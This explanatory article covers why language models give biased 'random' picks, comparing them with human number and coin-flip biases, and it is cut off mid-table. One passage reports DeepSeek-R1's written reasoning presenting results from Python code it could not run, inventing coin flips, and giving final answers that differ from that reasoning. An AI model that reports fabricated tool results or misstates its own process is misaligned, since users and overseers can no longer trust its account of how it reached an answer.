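# Biased random choices in language models and what they reveal about sampling

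## How a language model's answer is drawn

Products like ChatGPT and Claude are built on large language models, which are programs that continue text. People often ask these products to pick something at random, such as a number, a side of a coin, or a winner from a list of names, but the picks are far from random. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a random integer between 1 and 100 in 200 separate requests, and it answered 47 every time. A fair generator would give 200 identical answers about once in 10^398 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave 42 in 78% of its 200 answers, and the most common answer differs among other models.

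Yet the software behind each of those answers does use a random number generator. Tracing an answer from the prompt onwards shows how 200 random draws can all produce 47.

### From prompt to answer

Language models read and write tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a number that the model produces in one step. Some models have a single token for "47", while others produce "4" and then "7".

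For any given text, the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. With zᵢ for the logit of token i and T for the temperature, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives it as:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The sum in the denominator runs over all tokens, so the probabilities add up to 1. The user or operator sets the temperature. Suppose "42" has a logit 2 points above that of "37" and all other tokens have negligible probability. At T = 1 the odds are e² to 1, or 88% against 12%. Doubling the temperature halves the logit gap and gives 73% against 27%, while a temperature of 0.5 doubles the gap and gives 98% against 2%. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) points out that temperature keeps the tokens in the same order, so no positive temperature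 makes "37" more likely than "42". At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the software picks the token with the highest logit (greedy decoding).

Because probability depends exponentially on the logits, a modest gap between two logits produces lopsided odds. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, the logit for A was 14.75 higher than the logit for B. At T = 1, that gap makes A about 2.5 million times as likely as B, whereas a gap of 0.85 would give the requested odds.

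One can picture the probabilities as segments laid end to end on a line from 0 to 1. The sampling software generates a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and outputs the token whose segment contains it. That token joins the text, the network computes new logits for the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the software draws a token that marks the end. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, describe this sampling step as external to the model. The network itself is a fixed calculation with no random step. Jang and colleagues write that "decoding supplies the randomness", where decoding means everything the software does after it receives the logits.

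So 200 draws can all land on 47 if the segment for 47 covers nearly the whole line. If it covered 98% of the line, all 200 would still land there less than one time in fifty.

### Rounding noise

The same prompt can yield slightly different probabilities from one run to the next. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from September 2025, traces these differences to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding them in a different order can change the last digits. Servers process many users' requests in one batch, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. A user's logits therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is.

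The effect can build up over a long answer. Thinking Machines ran one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero on a large Qwen model and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, but at the next token 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Once the engineers fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 texts matched. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in models that write out their reasoning, rounding differences in early tokens can lead to quite different chains of reasoning.

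Rounding noise hardly affects a one-word answer. Fu and colleagues repeated prompts 50 times on four kinds of processor and found that token probabilities changed noticeably only when they were between roughly 0.2 and 0.8, where several candidates compete. Near 0 or 1 the softmax is almost flat, so the same change in the logits barely changes the probability. Rounding noise is therefore very unlikely to make a model's answer look random when the model puts 99% of its probability on one number.

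### What a good random choice would look like

Calibrated randomization means choosing so that, over many choices, each option's frequency matches its intended probability. For a random number from 1 to 100, that probability is 1% for each number. For a coin weighted towards heads, it might be 70% for heads and 30% for tails.

Researchers more often use "calibrated" to mean that a model's confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 90% of the answers that a calibrated model gives with 90% confidence are correct. A request for a random number has no correct answer, so a model could be well calibrated on factual questions and still return 47 every time.

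Total variation distance measures how far a set of choices is from its target. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities for each option, and it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. In the 70/30 request, GPT-4o answered A in all 200 calls, so the differences are |1.00 − 0.70| = 0.30 for A and |0.00 − 0.30| = 0.30 for B, and the distance is 0.30. If the target is an even choice among 100 numbers, a model that always answers 47 has a distance of 0.99, the largest possible distance from that target for any distribution over those numbers.

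Small samples inflate the measured distance from uniform. A fair generator asked 200 times for a number from 1 to 100 would average a distance of about 0.27, because some numbers would come up four times and others not at all. A distance of 0.3 is therefore almost no evidence of bias in such a sample, though it would be strong evidence in 200 coin flips.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, without comparing it to a target. In bits, it is −Σ p log₂ p. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, a 70/30 coin has 0.88, an even choice among 100 numbers has 6.64, and a model that always answers 47 has 0. Different distributions can have the same entropy. A coin that lands heads 30% of the time has the same entropy as one that lands heads 70% of the time, although the total variation distance between them is 0.40.

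In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) gave 165 models ten small tasks, such as picking a random number, naming a random city and flipping a coin, in four languages. The median entropy was 1.00 bit, which means that a typical model's answers to a typical question were about as varied as the flips of one fair coin. That median mixes coin flips, which cannot exceed 1 bit, with tasks that allow more than 6.

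### Where the choice goes wrong

The probabilities the network computes, the decoding settings, and the text before the answer can each bias a language model's random choice. A tally of answers combines their effects.

When a model's weights are public, a researcher can read the probabilities directly instead of tallying answers. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) did this for 18 families of small models. For each integer, Ansari multiplied the probabilities of its tokens, then multiplied the result by the probability that the model stops there. Without that last factor, the probability of "1" would include the probability of every number that begins with 1. As a check, Ansari drew 5,000 answers from one model. Its most likely number had a computed probability of 0.579 and made up 0.587 of the draws, so the bias came from the model's probabilities and not from the random number generator.

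Much depends on the model's training. A base model has learned only to predict text. Post-training is everything that comes after: instruction tuning on examples of requests and good responses, preference tuning that rewards the answers human or machine raters prefer, and reinforcement learning on tasks. Gu and colleagues asked for a uniform random digit and read off the probabilities for the first token of the answer, with reasoning turned off. These are their figures, in percent, for OLMo3-7B, an open model, before and after post-training:

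| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.3 | 5.9 | 8.0 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 12.4 | 10.0 | 11.7 | 9.4 | 5.7 |
| Post-trained | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 69.4 | 4.4 | 8.3 | 0.1 | 15.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The base model's distribution over digits is 0.11 from uniform and has 3.27 bits of entropy out of a possible 3.32. The post-trained model's distribution is 0.65 from uniform and has 1.46 bits, less than an even choice among three digits would have.

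Besides temperature, the decoding settings include top-p truncation, which keeps the likeliest tokens until their probabilities add up to p, discards the rest and rescales what remains. This distorts the output even of a model whose probabilities are perfectly uniform. With 100 equally likely one-token numbers and p = 0.95, five of them can never come up. In Ansari's measurements for numbers from 1 to 30 at temperature 1, a top-p of 0.95 changed the distribution by a median total variation distance of only 0.035, and never by more than 0.082. Larger changes occurred at lower temperatures. For one small model at temperature 0.7, truncation reduced the possible answers from 30 numbers to five on one machine and to 11 on another, because a rounding difference changed which numbers were kept.

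This evidence suggests that decoding settings usually contribute little to the bias, though greedy decoding turns even a slight bias into the same answer every time. The settings of commercial models are often impossible to check. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) reports calling six current models 200 times each on 1 September 2026 without specifying any decoding parameters, and lists the providers' default settings as unknown.

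Every logit depends on all the text before it, including details that should not affect the answer. Gu and colleagues asked a model to pick uniformly from "left, right, up, down, fire", and it favoured "up". When they listed the same words as "up, down, left, right, fire", it favoured "left" and "right".

The model's own output counts as earlier text too. Many current models write a long passage of reasoning before they answer, and the software makes a random draw at every token of it. If that passage ends by settling on 7, the final "7" is almost certain to be drawn, and its probabilities are of very little use for learning how the model arrived at 7. For this reason, Gu and colleagues turned reasoning off before reading probabilities. Bruckner excluded models whose reasoning cannot be switched off, on the grounds that an answer after reasoning comes from a different process. With some services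 it was hard to tell whether the model had reasoned, because they billed for 40 to 60 tokens per one-word answer but showed no reasoning.

The extra draws made during reasoning do not make the final one fair. Gu and colleagues collected digits from Qwen3 and Gemini models with reasoning on, and the digits still failed every test of uniformity. With reasoning off, Qwen3 did worse and answered 42 every time it was asked for a number from 1 to 100.

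### Separate calls and lists

Past choices are also earlier text, so how an experimenter collects the answers matters a great deal. Independent calls are repeated requests in fresh conversations, which don't contain the model's previous answers. Each answer is a new draw from the same probabilities, apart from rounding differences. Independent answers can still be identical, as the 200 answers of 47 were.

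Treating the answers as independent assumes that the provider computes each one afresh. Bruckner found that 13.4% of requests reused stored work on the prompt, which saves computation without changing the probabilities. Replaying a stored answer would break the independence, but Bruckner looked for suspiciously fast, identical replies and found no sign of any.

The alternative is to ask for many draws in one answer. The numbers the model has already written are then part of its input for the next one, so it can even out the totals as it goes. Ansari notes that the two methods gave different results in Zhao, Du and Wang's *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), which concludes that current models "lack a functional internal sampler".

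When Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 20 draws at a time, the totals came within 0.05 of the target on all five distributions they tried, including a fair coin and the 70/30 choice. But the ten lists for each target had the same items in almost the same order, so anyone who had seen one list could have predicted most of the next. When they asked for a list of only one item, the earlier failure returned.

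## Single picks: the answers people and models favour

Asking for only one answer rules out any influence from earlier answers. Psychologists have asked people for single answers since the early 1970s, and people's picks are uneven too.

### One number from each of many people

The best-known study is *The Predominance of Seven and the Apparent Spontaneity of Numerical Choices* (1976), by the Yale psychologists Michael Kubovy and Joseph Psotka. They stopped 558 people and asked each to name the first number from 0 to 9 that came to mind. Ansari reports that this and three earlier studies gave 1,770 answers in total, of which 28.4% were 7, compared with the 10% expected if people chose evenly.

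Perhaps people simply like 7, which has many cultural associations, such as the days of the week and the deadly sins. Kubovy and Psotka tested this by changing the range and by casually adding "like 7" to the question. The figures below come from Ansari's account and The Ruffian, Ian Leslie's newsletter.

| Request | Number | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | 7 | 28.4% |
| 0 to 9, with the hint "like 7" | 7 | about 17% |
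| 6 to 15 | 7 | about 17% |
| 20 to 29 | 27 | 27.7% |
| 70 to 79 | 77 | 15.5% |

Every range contains ten numbers, so the fair share is 10% in each row. A simple liking for 7 would not fade when the range moved from 0–9 to 6–15. Kubovy and Psotka concluded that people pick a number so that "it will appear to comply with the request for a spontaneous response". A number looks spontaneous when there is no obvious reason to choose it. They conjectured that people rule out 0 and 1 as endpoints, 5 as the midpoint, and the multiples of 2 and 3, which leaves 7. Between 6 and 15, 11 and 13 pass the same test, which would draw some picks away from 7. After the hint, 7 looks like a copy of the experimenter's example, and Kubovy and Psotka thought that 77 looked trite. The conjecture explains the popularity of 27, a multiple of 3, only if people judge the last digit on its own.

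Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2001), in *Randomness and Coincidences*, turned this idea into a formula. A random process produces 6 and 7 equally often, so probability alone cannot explain why 7 looks more random. Their measure compares how likely a number is under a random process and under a process that follows some rule:

randomness(x) = log [ P(x | random) / P(x | regular) ]

The regular process picks one of several equally likely rules, then picks evenly among the digits that satisfy it. The rules are multiples of 2, 3 and 5, powers of 2, the endpoints, and a catch-all that allows any digit. Only the catch-all allows 7, and it contributes 1/10. 6 gets the same 1/10, plus 1/5 as one of five multiples of 2 and 1/3 as one of three multiples of 3, for a total of 0.63. The regular process is about six times as likely to produce 6 as 7, so 7 is better evidence of a random process.

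This measure ranks the ten digits in almost the same order as people's answers do (rank correlation 0.99). The close fit is less impressive because Griffiths and Tenenbaum based their rules partly on Kubovy and Psotka's explanation of the same data.

Favourite numbers vary between countries. *A short note on number preference* (Gauvrit and Delahaye, 2011) cites studies in which 9 beat 7 in Nigeria, 3 came first in Turkey, and lottery players in Taiwan preferred 8 to 7. IFLScience, however, describes studies that found the preference for 7 among 533 schoolchildren and, later, in Kenya and Australia. Arithmetic is the same everywhere, but Gauvrit and Delahaye suggest that culture may affect which properties of a number people notice.

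Lottery players may also bet on numbers they like, which are not necessarily the numbers they would give as random. *The Consistency of Random Numbers* (Nelson, 2013), a post on the blog Data Colada, compared the two. Of 567 people, one group gave a random number between 1 and 100 and the other gave a favourite number. The random numbers averaged 46.9 and the favourites 30.7, while uniformly random choices would average 50.5. The correlation between a number's popularity in the two groups was 0.48. The notable favourites were 7, 13, 42 and 69, while 5, 67 and 69 tied as the most common random numbers. Each group gave only about three answers per number, so a few people could have changed which numbers were most popular.

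Derek Muller's team ran a much larger survey for Veritasium's *Why is this number everywhere?*, a video about the number 37, asking 200,000 people for a random number. According to Upworthy, the most common answers were 7, 73, 77 and 37. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, adds that multiples of 10 were the least popular. When asked which number people would pick least, the respondents named 73 and 37. This fits well with Kubovy and Psotka's account, in which people choose these numbers because they seem like numbers that nobody would choose.

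### What models answer

Research on models began with *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?* (2023), a workshop paper by Hopkins, Renda and Carbin. They studied whole sequences of numbers and found that models often failed to produce a uniform distribution when asked for one. According to Ansari's summary, the models could not reproduce other requested distributions either. Later studies asked models for one answer per call.

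The largest of these is Bruckner's census of July 2026. Bruckner started from the 342 models on OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, and kept 165 chat models. The ten tasks asked for:

- a random number from 1 to 10 and another from 1 to 100;
- a random letter, word, colour, animal and city;
- a coin flip;
- a favourite number and a favourite colour.

Each model received each task in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Bruckner sampled most models 30 times per task and language at temperature 1, and the most expensive ones 15 times. The census came to about 326,000 responses and cost $34.44.

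Across all combinations of model, task and language, the most common answer had a median share of 71%, in line with the median entropy of 1.00 bit given earlier. In nearly a third of the combinations, every draw gave the same answer. Small samples exaggerate the concentration somewhat. The measured entropy of 30 draws cannot exceed log₂ 30 = 4.9 bits, so even a perfect generator of numbers from 1 to 100 would measure well below its true entropy of 6.64 bits. But sample size cannot explain a median of 1 bit or 30 identical answers.

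Models differ in what they favour. When asked in English for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47, Llama 3.3 mostly answered 53, and GPT-4o mostly answered 42, 37 or 57.

Jang and colleagues looked more closely at GPT-4o, with 200 calls for each of five kinds of random pick:

| Request | Most common answer | Share | Answers that occurred |
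|---|---|---|---|
| Integer from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% | 15 of 100 |
| Integer from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% | 4 of 10 |
| Letter from A to Z | G | 47% | 16 of 26 |
| Coin flip | heads | 85% | both |
| Decimal from 0 to 1 | none (average 0.55) | – | 0.27 to 0.76 |

None of the decimals fell in the bottom quarter or the top fifth of the range. Their standard deviation was 0.11, compared with 0.29 for a uniform distribution.

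Jang and colleagues then told GPT-4o not to pick its favoured answer. It never gave the forbidden answer, but when picking numbers it favoured another one instead. With 42 forbidden, it gave 37 in 52% of calls, and with 7 forbidden, it gave 3 in 71%. So the concentration does not depend on one particular number. Letters were spread more evenly. With G forbidden, the most common letter, K, appeared in only 15.5% of calls, and 22 of the 25 remaining letters occurred.

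GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models vary widely on the same test. Gemini 3 Flash answered 42 in 91% of calls, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 every time. DeepSeek V3.2 favoured 1, at 33%, although most models hardly ever give an endpoint. GPT-5.4 was by far the most varied. It gave 59 different numbers, and its favoured answer, 73, came up in only 11% of calls. A fair generator would produce about 87 different numbers in 200 draws, and its most common number would rarely exceed 4%, so GPT-5.4 was still biased, but much less than GPT-4o. Newer models are not always more varied, however, since Claude Sonnet 5 still favoured 47 in Bruckner's census.

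Models agree more when the range is small. In *Picking a Random Number*, Mihalik reports that every model on a personal benchmark favoured 4 when choosing from 1 to 6, and that each major lab had at least one model that always gave 4. In Ansari's calculations for small instruction-tuned models, 3 was the most likely number from 1 to 5 in 30 of 33 combinations of model and prompt format, and 7 was the most likely from 1 to 10 in 28 of 33. The combinations agreed less from 1 to 100, where 42 was the most common favourite, but 73 led in six, 47 in two and 37 in one. These models almost never gave multiples of 10 in that range, and the typical model gave 1 and 100 less than a ten-thousandth as often as an average number between them.

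The same model's favourite can also change with the prompt. When Ansari asked Qwen3-8B for a random integer from 1 to 30, the probability of 17 was at least 96%. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, used different prompts and let the model write its own opening words before the number. They measured 53% for 15 and 47% for 17.

Huang and Liu also changed the pick by editing the network as it ran. In each of three Qwen3 models, they found one neuron, a single intermediate value in the network's calculation, that strongly influenced the answer. When they set it to zero and asked for numbers from 1 to 40 in several new wordings, the share of 17 rose from 2% to 77% in Qwen3-4B and from 15% to 95% in Qwen3-8B. A hundred randomly chosen neurons with similar output weights had almost no effect. In two larger models, no single neuron met their criteria. The experiment does not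 explain why these models favour 17.

### Prompt language and visible reasoning

Coronado-Blázquez asked six models for random numbers in seven languages, using three ranges and six temperatures, with 100 calls for each combination, or 75,600 in all. Overall, 7 was clearly the most common answer from 1 to 10, but its lead depended on the language. At temperature 2, Gemini 2.0 answered 7 in all of its English calls, 80% of its Russian calls, 54% of its Spanish calls and 34% of its Japanese calls. For numbers from 1 to 5, Gemini's most common answer in Japanese was 1, although 3 was the usual answer elsewhere.

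Coronado-Blázquez attributes these differences to patterns in each language's training text. The experiment cannot confirm that, and the cultural parallels are inconsistent. When asked in Chinese for a number between 1 and 10, Llama 3.1 favoured 8, which resembles the preference of Taiwanese lottery players, but it also favoured 8 in Russian.

One of the six models, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, writes out its reasoning before it answers, sometimes for several minutes. These texts contain up to 40 candidate numbers and various methods for choosing one. In more than 60% of them, the model proposes using a random number function in Python. It had no way to run code, but many of the texts include a result anyway. About 60% describe dice, coins or numbers in a hat, half turn a word into a number, and 30% use the date or time. In many texts, the model then abandons the method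 as too complicated and just names a number, often 42 or 73.

In one text, a model uses seven coin flips to pick a number from 1 to 100. It reads the flips as a binary number from 0 to 127, adds 1 if the result is at most 99, and otherwise subtracts 28. According to the text, every outcome gives a different number, which is impossible with 128 outcomes and only 100 numbers. The numbers from 72 to 99 each come up in two ways, so they are twice as likely as the rest. A more basic problem is that the model made up the flips itself. It wrote heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails, heads, which gives 74.

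DeepSeek-R1's final number often differed from the one it had reached in its written reasoning, and its answers were hardly more varied than those of some models that wrote none. On Coronado-Blázquez's index of randomness, which is higher for more varied answers, it averaged 0.06 for numbers from 1 to 5, while Llama 3.1 and Mistral scored 0.05 without written reasoning and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.004. These scores compare different models, so they cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. Gu and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing Qwen3 with reasoning on and off, and they found that reasoning made its answers more varied but still not uniform.

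### Comparing a crowd with one model

People and models both favour 7 in the range up to 10, and 37 and 73 in the range up to 100. Both tend to avoid round numbers. The main difference is 42, which several models favour. In Nelson's experiment, it stood out among people's favourite numbers but not among their random ones. Coronado-Blázquez traces its fame to Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which 42 is the answer to the meaning of life. In the Veritasium survey, 7 and 77 were among the most common answers, but neither is the favourite of any model described above for numbers up to 100. Coronado-Blázquez also suggests that both people and models lean towards large numbers. Nelson's data do not support this for people, whose random numbers averaged slightly below the middle of the range.

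Models' answers are also far more concentrated than people's. About 28% of people said 7, while GPT-4o said it 97% of the time. In a test by the consultancy Springboards, reported in The Ruffian, GPT answered 7 in 92 of 100 attempts, Claude in 90 and Gemini in all 100. Two strangers would both say 7 about 8% of the time, compared with about 94% for two independent calls to GPT-4o. Kubovy and Psotka asked people for the first number that came to mind between 0 and 9, whereas the models had to give a random number from 1 to 10, but that difference is unlikely to account for so large a gap.

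It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that a model is more predictable than a person. The human figure describes a crowd in which each person answered once. The variety in a crowd's answers has two sources, which entropy separates:

H(answer) = H(answer | person) + I(answer; person)

The first term on the right is the average unpredictability of one person's answer. The second, called mutual information, is the part of the variety that comes from differences between people. If each person had one fixed number and always gave it, the first term would be zero, but 28% of the crowd could still say 7. Surveys that ask each person once measure only the total.

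Repeated calls to one model correspond to the first term alone. Pooling the answers of many models would be closer to the human surveys. Jang and colleagues tested six models on numbers from 1 to 100. In an equal mixture of their answers, 42 would make up at least 28%, 47 at least 17% and 53 at least 15%. That mixture looks much more like a crowd's answers, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 always answered 47. For numbers from 1 to 10, pooling would help much less, because most models favour 7.

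The other way to match the conditions would be to ask one person the same question 200 times, but people remember their previous answers, so the answers would not be independent. The available human data can show that a crowd's answers are more varied than those from repeated calls to one model, but not how varied a single person's answers would be.

### Identifying a model by its favourites

Because different models have different favourites, a set of random picks can help identify the model that produced them. Bruckner designed the census for this purpose. Customers often reach a model through a reseller or another company's servers, where they cannot see which model is running, and a provider could save money by substituting a cheaper one.

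Bruckner's test compares a provider's answers with reference answers from a trusted source, such as the model's developer. With ten tasks in four languages, each model has 40 distributions. For each of the 40, the test computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of answers, P and Q:

JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − ½ [H(P) + H(Q)]

Here H is entropy in bits and (P + Q)/2 is an equal mixture of the two distributions. If one model always answers 42 and another always answers 47, each has zero entropy and the mixture has 1 bit, so the divergence is 1, the maximum. Identical distributions have a divergence of 0. The provider's claim passes the test if the average of the 40 values is below a threshold.

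To measure the accuracy, Bruckner split each model's answers into two halves and compared the halves, which gave 165 pairs from the same model and 27,060 pairs from different models. The equal error rate was 7.3%, meaning that at one threshold the method wrongly rejected 7.3% of the same-model pairs and wrongly accepted 7.3% of the different-model pairs. One task in one language gave an equal error rate of 23.3%, and eight combinations of task and language, about 120 requests, brought it down to 10.6%.

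An error rate of 7.3% is low enough for screening but too high to prove that a provider has served the wrong model. Suppose 5 of 100 providers do so. The test would catch four or five of them and wrongly flag about seven honest providers, so most of its alarms would be false. Real substitutions may also be harder to detect than the mismatched pairs in the trial, which came from across the catalogue, because a compressed copy of the advertised model would probably give more similar answers.

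The same model can also give different answers on different companies' servers. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers that offered the same model. The median distance between their answers was 0.227, compared with 0.140 between halves of one model's answers and 0.463 between different models. In ten pairs, the providers' answers were further apart than those of the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. Some of these providers may have substituted another model, but updates and authorized compression could have the same effect.

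Random picks also give some information about which family a model comes from. Bruckner assigned each model to the family of the model whose answers were most similar, and this was correct for 59.5% of models, compared with 18.4% by chance. The answers of Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, were at a distance of 0.141 from those of an open Qwen model, about as close as two halves of one model's answers are to each other. But further training can erase the similarity within a family. Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B is derived from Llama, yet its answers were closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model.

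The method also needs a trusted reference, which goes out of date whenever the developer updates the model. Bruckner expects the method to work with reworded requests but has not tested this. If it does, a provider would find it hard to recognize the test requests and send only those to the genuine model. The error rates above do not apply to models that must reason before they answer, such as OpenAI's o-series, because the census left them out.

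## Sequences: how people and models avoid repeats

A series of answers can be far from random even if every answer comes up equally often. The sequence 0, 1, 2, …, 9, 0, 1, 2, … uses each digit 10% of the time, but anyone who has seen one cycle can predict the rest. Sexton and Cooper (2014), in *An architecturally constrained model of random number generation*, use this kind of cycle to explain why psychologists need more than one measure of randomness.

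The missing property is independence, which means that earlier draws do not change the probabilities of the next one:

P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) = P(xₜ)

A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads after any four flips, even four heads in a row.

Independent draws repeat themselves more than most people expect. Suppose a fair generator picks ten integers from 0 to 10. The first can be any of the eleven. To avoid a repeat, the second must be one of the ten others, the third one of the remaining nine, and so on, so the probability of a list with no repeats is

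(11/11) × (10/11) × (9/11) × … × (2/11) = 11!/11¹⁰ ≈ 0.0015

or about 0.15%. The average list has 6.8 different numbers and 3.2 repeats. Coin flips are also less balanced than they may seem. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten flips, 252 have exactly five heads, so a fair coin splits evenly only about 25% of the time.

### What people do

In a common experiment, people imagine a coin and write down its flips. For *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?*, Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan (2017) collected strings of eight flips from online workers, who had 30 seconds for each. The researchers told the workers they would be paid only if software could not confidently tell their strings from real flips. After removing people who kept entering the same string, the researchers had 21,975 strings from 471 people.

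The alternation rate, the share of flips that differ from the one before, was 52.7% in these strings, compared with 50% for a fair coin. The strings also had too few long runs of one side, and too few of them had a large majority of heads or tails. Other studies have found stronger effects. In older data from Rapoport and Budescu, reprinted by Kleinberg and colleagues, only 30% of flips after three heads were heads, compared with 48% in the newer data. The online workers may have been more careful because they had to fool a detector.

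Kleinberg and colleagues also tested how well the first seven flips predict the eighth. Predicting a 50% chance of heads every time gives a mean squared error of 0.25. Their best method, a table of how often people had produced each string, reached 0.243. The error would be the same if every flip could be predicted with 58% confidence, so people's flips are only slightly predictable.

Habits are easier to see with more options. Angelike and Musch (2025), in *An improved modeling approach to investigate biases in human random number generation*, analysed data from 830 people who each clicked 200 digits from 1 to 9 on a keypad. They described the choice of the next digit with a softmax, but with human habits in place of a model's logits:

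pᵢ ∝ exp(ε·rᵢ + δ·dᵢ + β·log₂ gᵢ)

For each digit i, rᵢ is 1 if choosing it would repeat the last digit and 0 otherwise, dᵢ is its distance from the last digit on the keypad, and gᵢ is the number of draws since it last came up. For a fair generator, all three coefficients would be zero. The coefficients on the terms in rᵢ, dᵢ and gᵢ averaged −0.41, −0.32 and 0.77, so people tended to avoid repeats, choose nearby keys and return to digits they had not used for a while. Each doubling of the number of draws since a digit last appeared multiplied its odds of being chosen by about 2.2.

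With coefficients fitted to each person, this model predicted 26.5% of the digits, compared with 11.1% by chance. Without the last term, it predicted only 15.9%. Cycling through the digits too evenly makes a person much more predictable than avoiding immediate repeats does, because avoiding a repeat still leaves eight possible digits. People also differed widely, and some repeated digits more often than expected by chance.

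People have the same preferences when they judge sequences they did not produce. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) notes that most people find TTHTHHTH more random than HTTTTTTT, although a fair coin has a 1 in 256 chance of giving either one. *The role of the working memory storage component* (Biesaga and Nowak, 2024) reports that experiments have found people consider sequences with 60 to 70% alternation more random than sequences with 50%. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) replicated the preference for extra alternation.

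### Why people do it

One explanation is that people misunderstand randomness. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people expect even a short sequence of coin flips to look like a typical long one, with equal numbers of heads and tails and no obvious pattern. So after three heads, people feel that tails is due, a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy.

Another explanation is that people know roughly what randomness looks like but cannot produce it. They have to remember what they have already said and suppress habits such as counting. Sexton and Cooper point to experiments in which people counted more when they had to answer faster. Magnetic stimulation of the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in suppressing habits, also increased counting, without making the digits' frequencies less even. A fixed but mistaken idea of randomness would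 not explain these changes, though Sexton and Cooper accept that it may contribute to the bias. *Joint Cognition* mentions a theory that people automatically suppress the answer they have just given, which might cause the shortage of repeats.

People also prefer extra alternation when they judge sequences, so difficulty in producing random sequences cannot be the whole explanation. Farmer, Warren and Hahn (2017), in *Who “Believes” in the Gambler’s Fallacy and Why?*, had 118 people both produce and judge sequences. The sequences they produced had an alternation rate of about 60%, and so did the sequences they judged most likely to come from a fair coin. Memory should matter much less when people judge a printed sequence, because they can reread it.

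In 2009, Ulrike Hahn and Paul Warren proposed that these intuitions fit the short sequences people actually experience. They assumed that people see limited stretches of random events and can hold only about the last four outcomes in mind. In 20 fair flips, HHHH and HHHT each occur 1.06 times on average, but HHHH is absent from about 53% of such sequences and HHHT from only about 25%. Occurrences of HHHH can overlap, so they are concentrated in fewer sequences. A run of six heads, for example, contains three of them, whereas occurrences of HHHT can never overlap. Someone who has watched many short sequences has therefore seen HHHT in more of them than HHHH. This makes the gambler's fallacy easier to understand but doesn't justify it, since the next flip after HHH is still equally likely to be heads or tails.

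Warren, Gostoli and colleagues (2017) tested the idea in *A Re-Examination of “Bias” in Human Randomness Perception*. Twelve students watched 600 fair binary digits in blocks of 20, then produced 600 of their own in the same way. The students' digits were biased in average frequency, because 0000 and 1111 each occurred about 0.7 times per block instead of 1.06. The researchers then calculated, for each of the 16 possible four-digit patterns, the share of blocks that contained it at least once. These shares had a correlation of 0.97 with those of a fair source.

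In simulations, even small biases lowered this correlation noticeably, so the close match is informative. But the correlation measures only whether the same patterns are relatively common or rare in both sets, and it can be high even if people produce too few runs. Warren and colleagues accept that people depart from ideal randomness. In a second experiment, 72 people produced sequences before and after watching a fair source. In a simple model fitted to their sequences, the probability of switching after three identical outcomes fell from about 76% to about 62%.

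Farmer and colleagues' experiment is a more specific test, because everyone watched the same 200 fair flips and only the breaks differed. One group saw blocks of 100, another blocks of 10 and a third blocks of 5. If people learn from the stretches they see, long blocks should change their behaviour most, since short blocks cut off long runs. Before watching, people produced HHHH about half as often as HHHT, counting the mirror-image patterns too. Afterwards, the ratio of HHHH to HHHT was 0.77 for blocks of 100 and 0.45 for blocks of 5. Alternation also fell most in the group with the longest blocks.

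Watching coin flips does not increase memory capacity, so memory limits alone cannot explain this improvement. But experience does not explain why people count more often when they are hurried. The two explanations are compatible, and each probably accounts for part of the bias.

Knowing that heads and tails are equally likely does not remove the intuition that tails is due after a run of heads. When Farmer and colleagues asked people how they would bet after five heads, 80% chose tails, but three quarters of that group also said that the two outcomes were equally likely.

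### Lists written by models

When a language model writes a short list, its earlier draws stay in its context, whereas a person might forget some of theirs. The model can still avoid repeats, and an early study found that ChatGPT avoided them far more than people did.

Harrison (2024), in *A Comparison of Large Language Model and Human Performance*, collected 10,000 sequences of random digits from ChatGPT-3.5, averaging 308 digits each, and compared them with data from an earlier study of 37 people. The table shows how often a digit was the same as, one higher than or one lower than the digit before it.

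| Next digit | Fair source | People | ChatGPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 10% | 7.6% | 0.1% |
| One higher | 9% | 15.4% | 6.3% |
| One lower | 9% | 16.9% | 7.8% |

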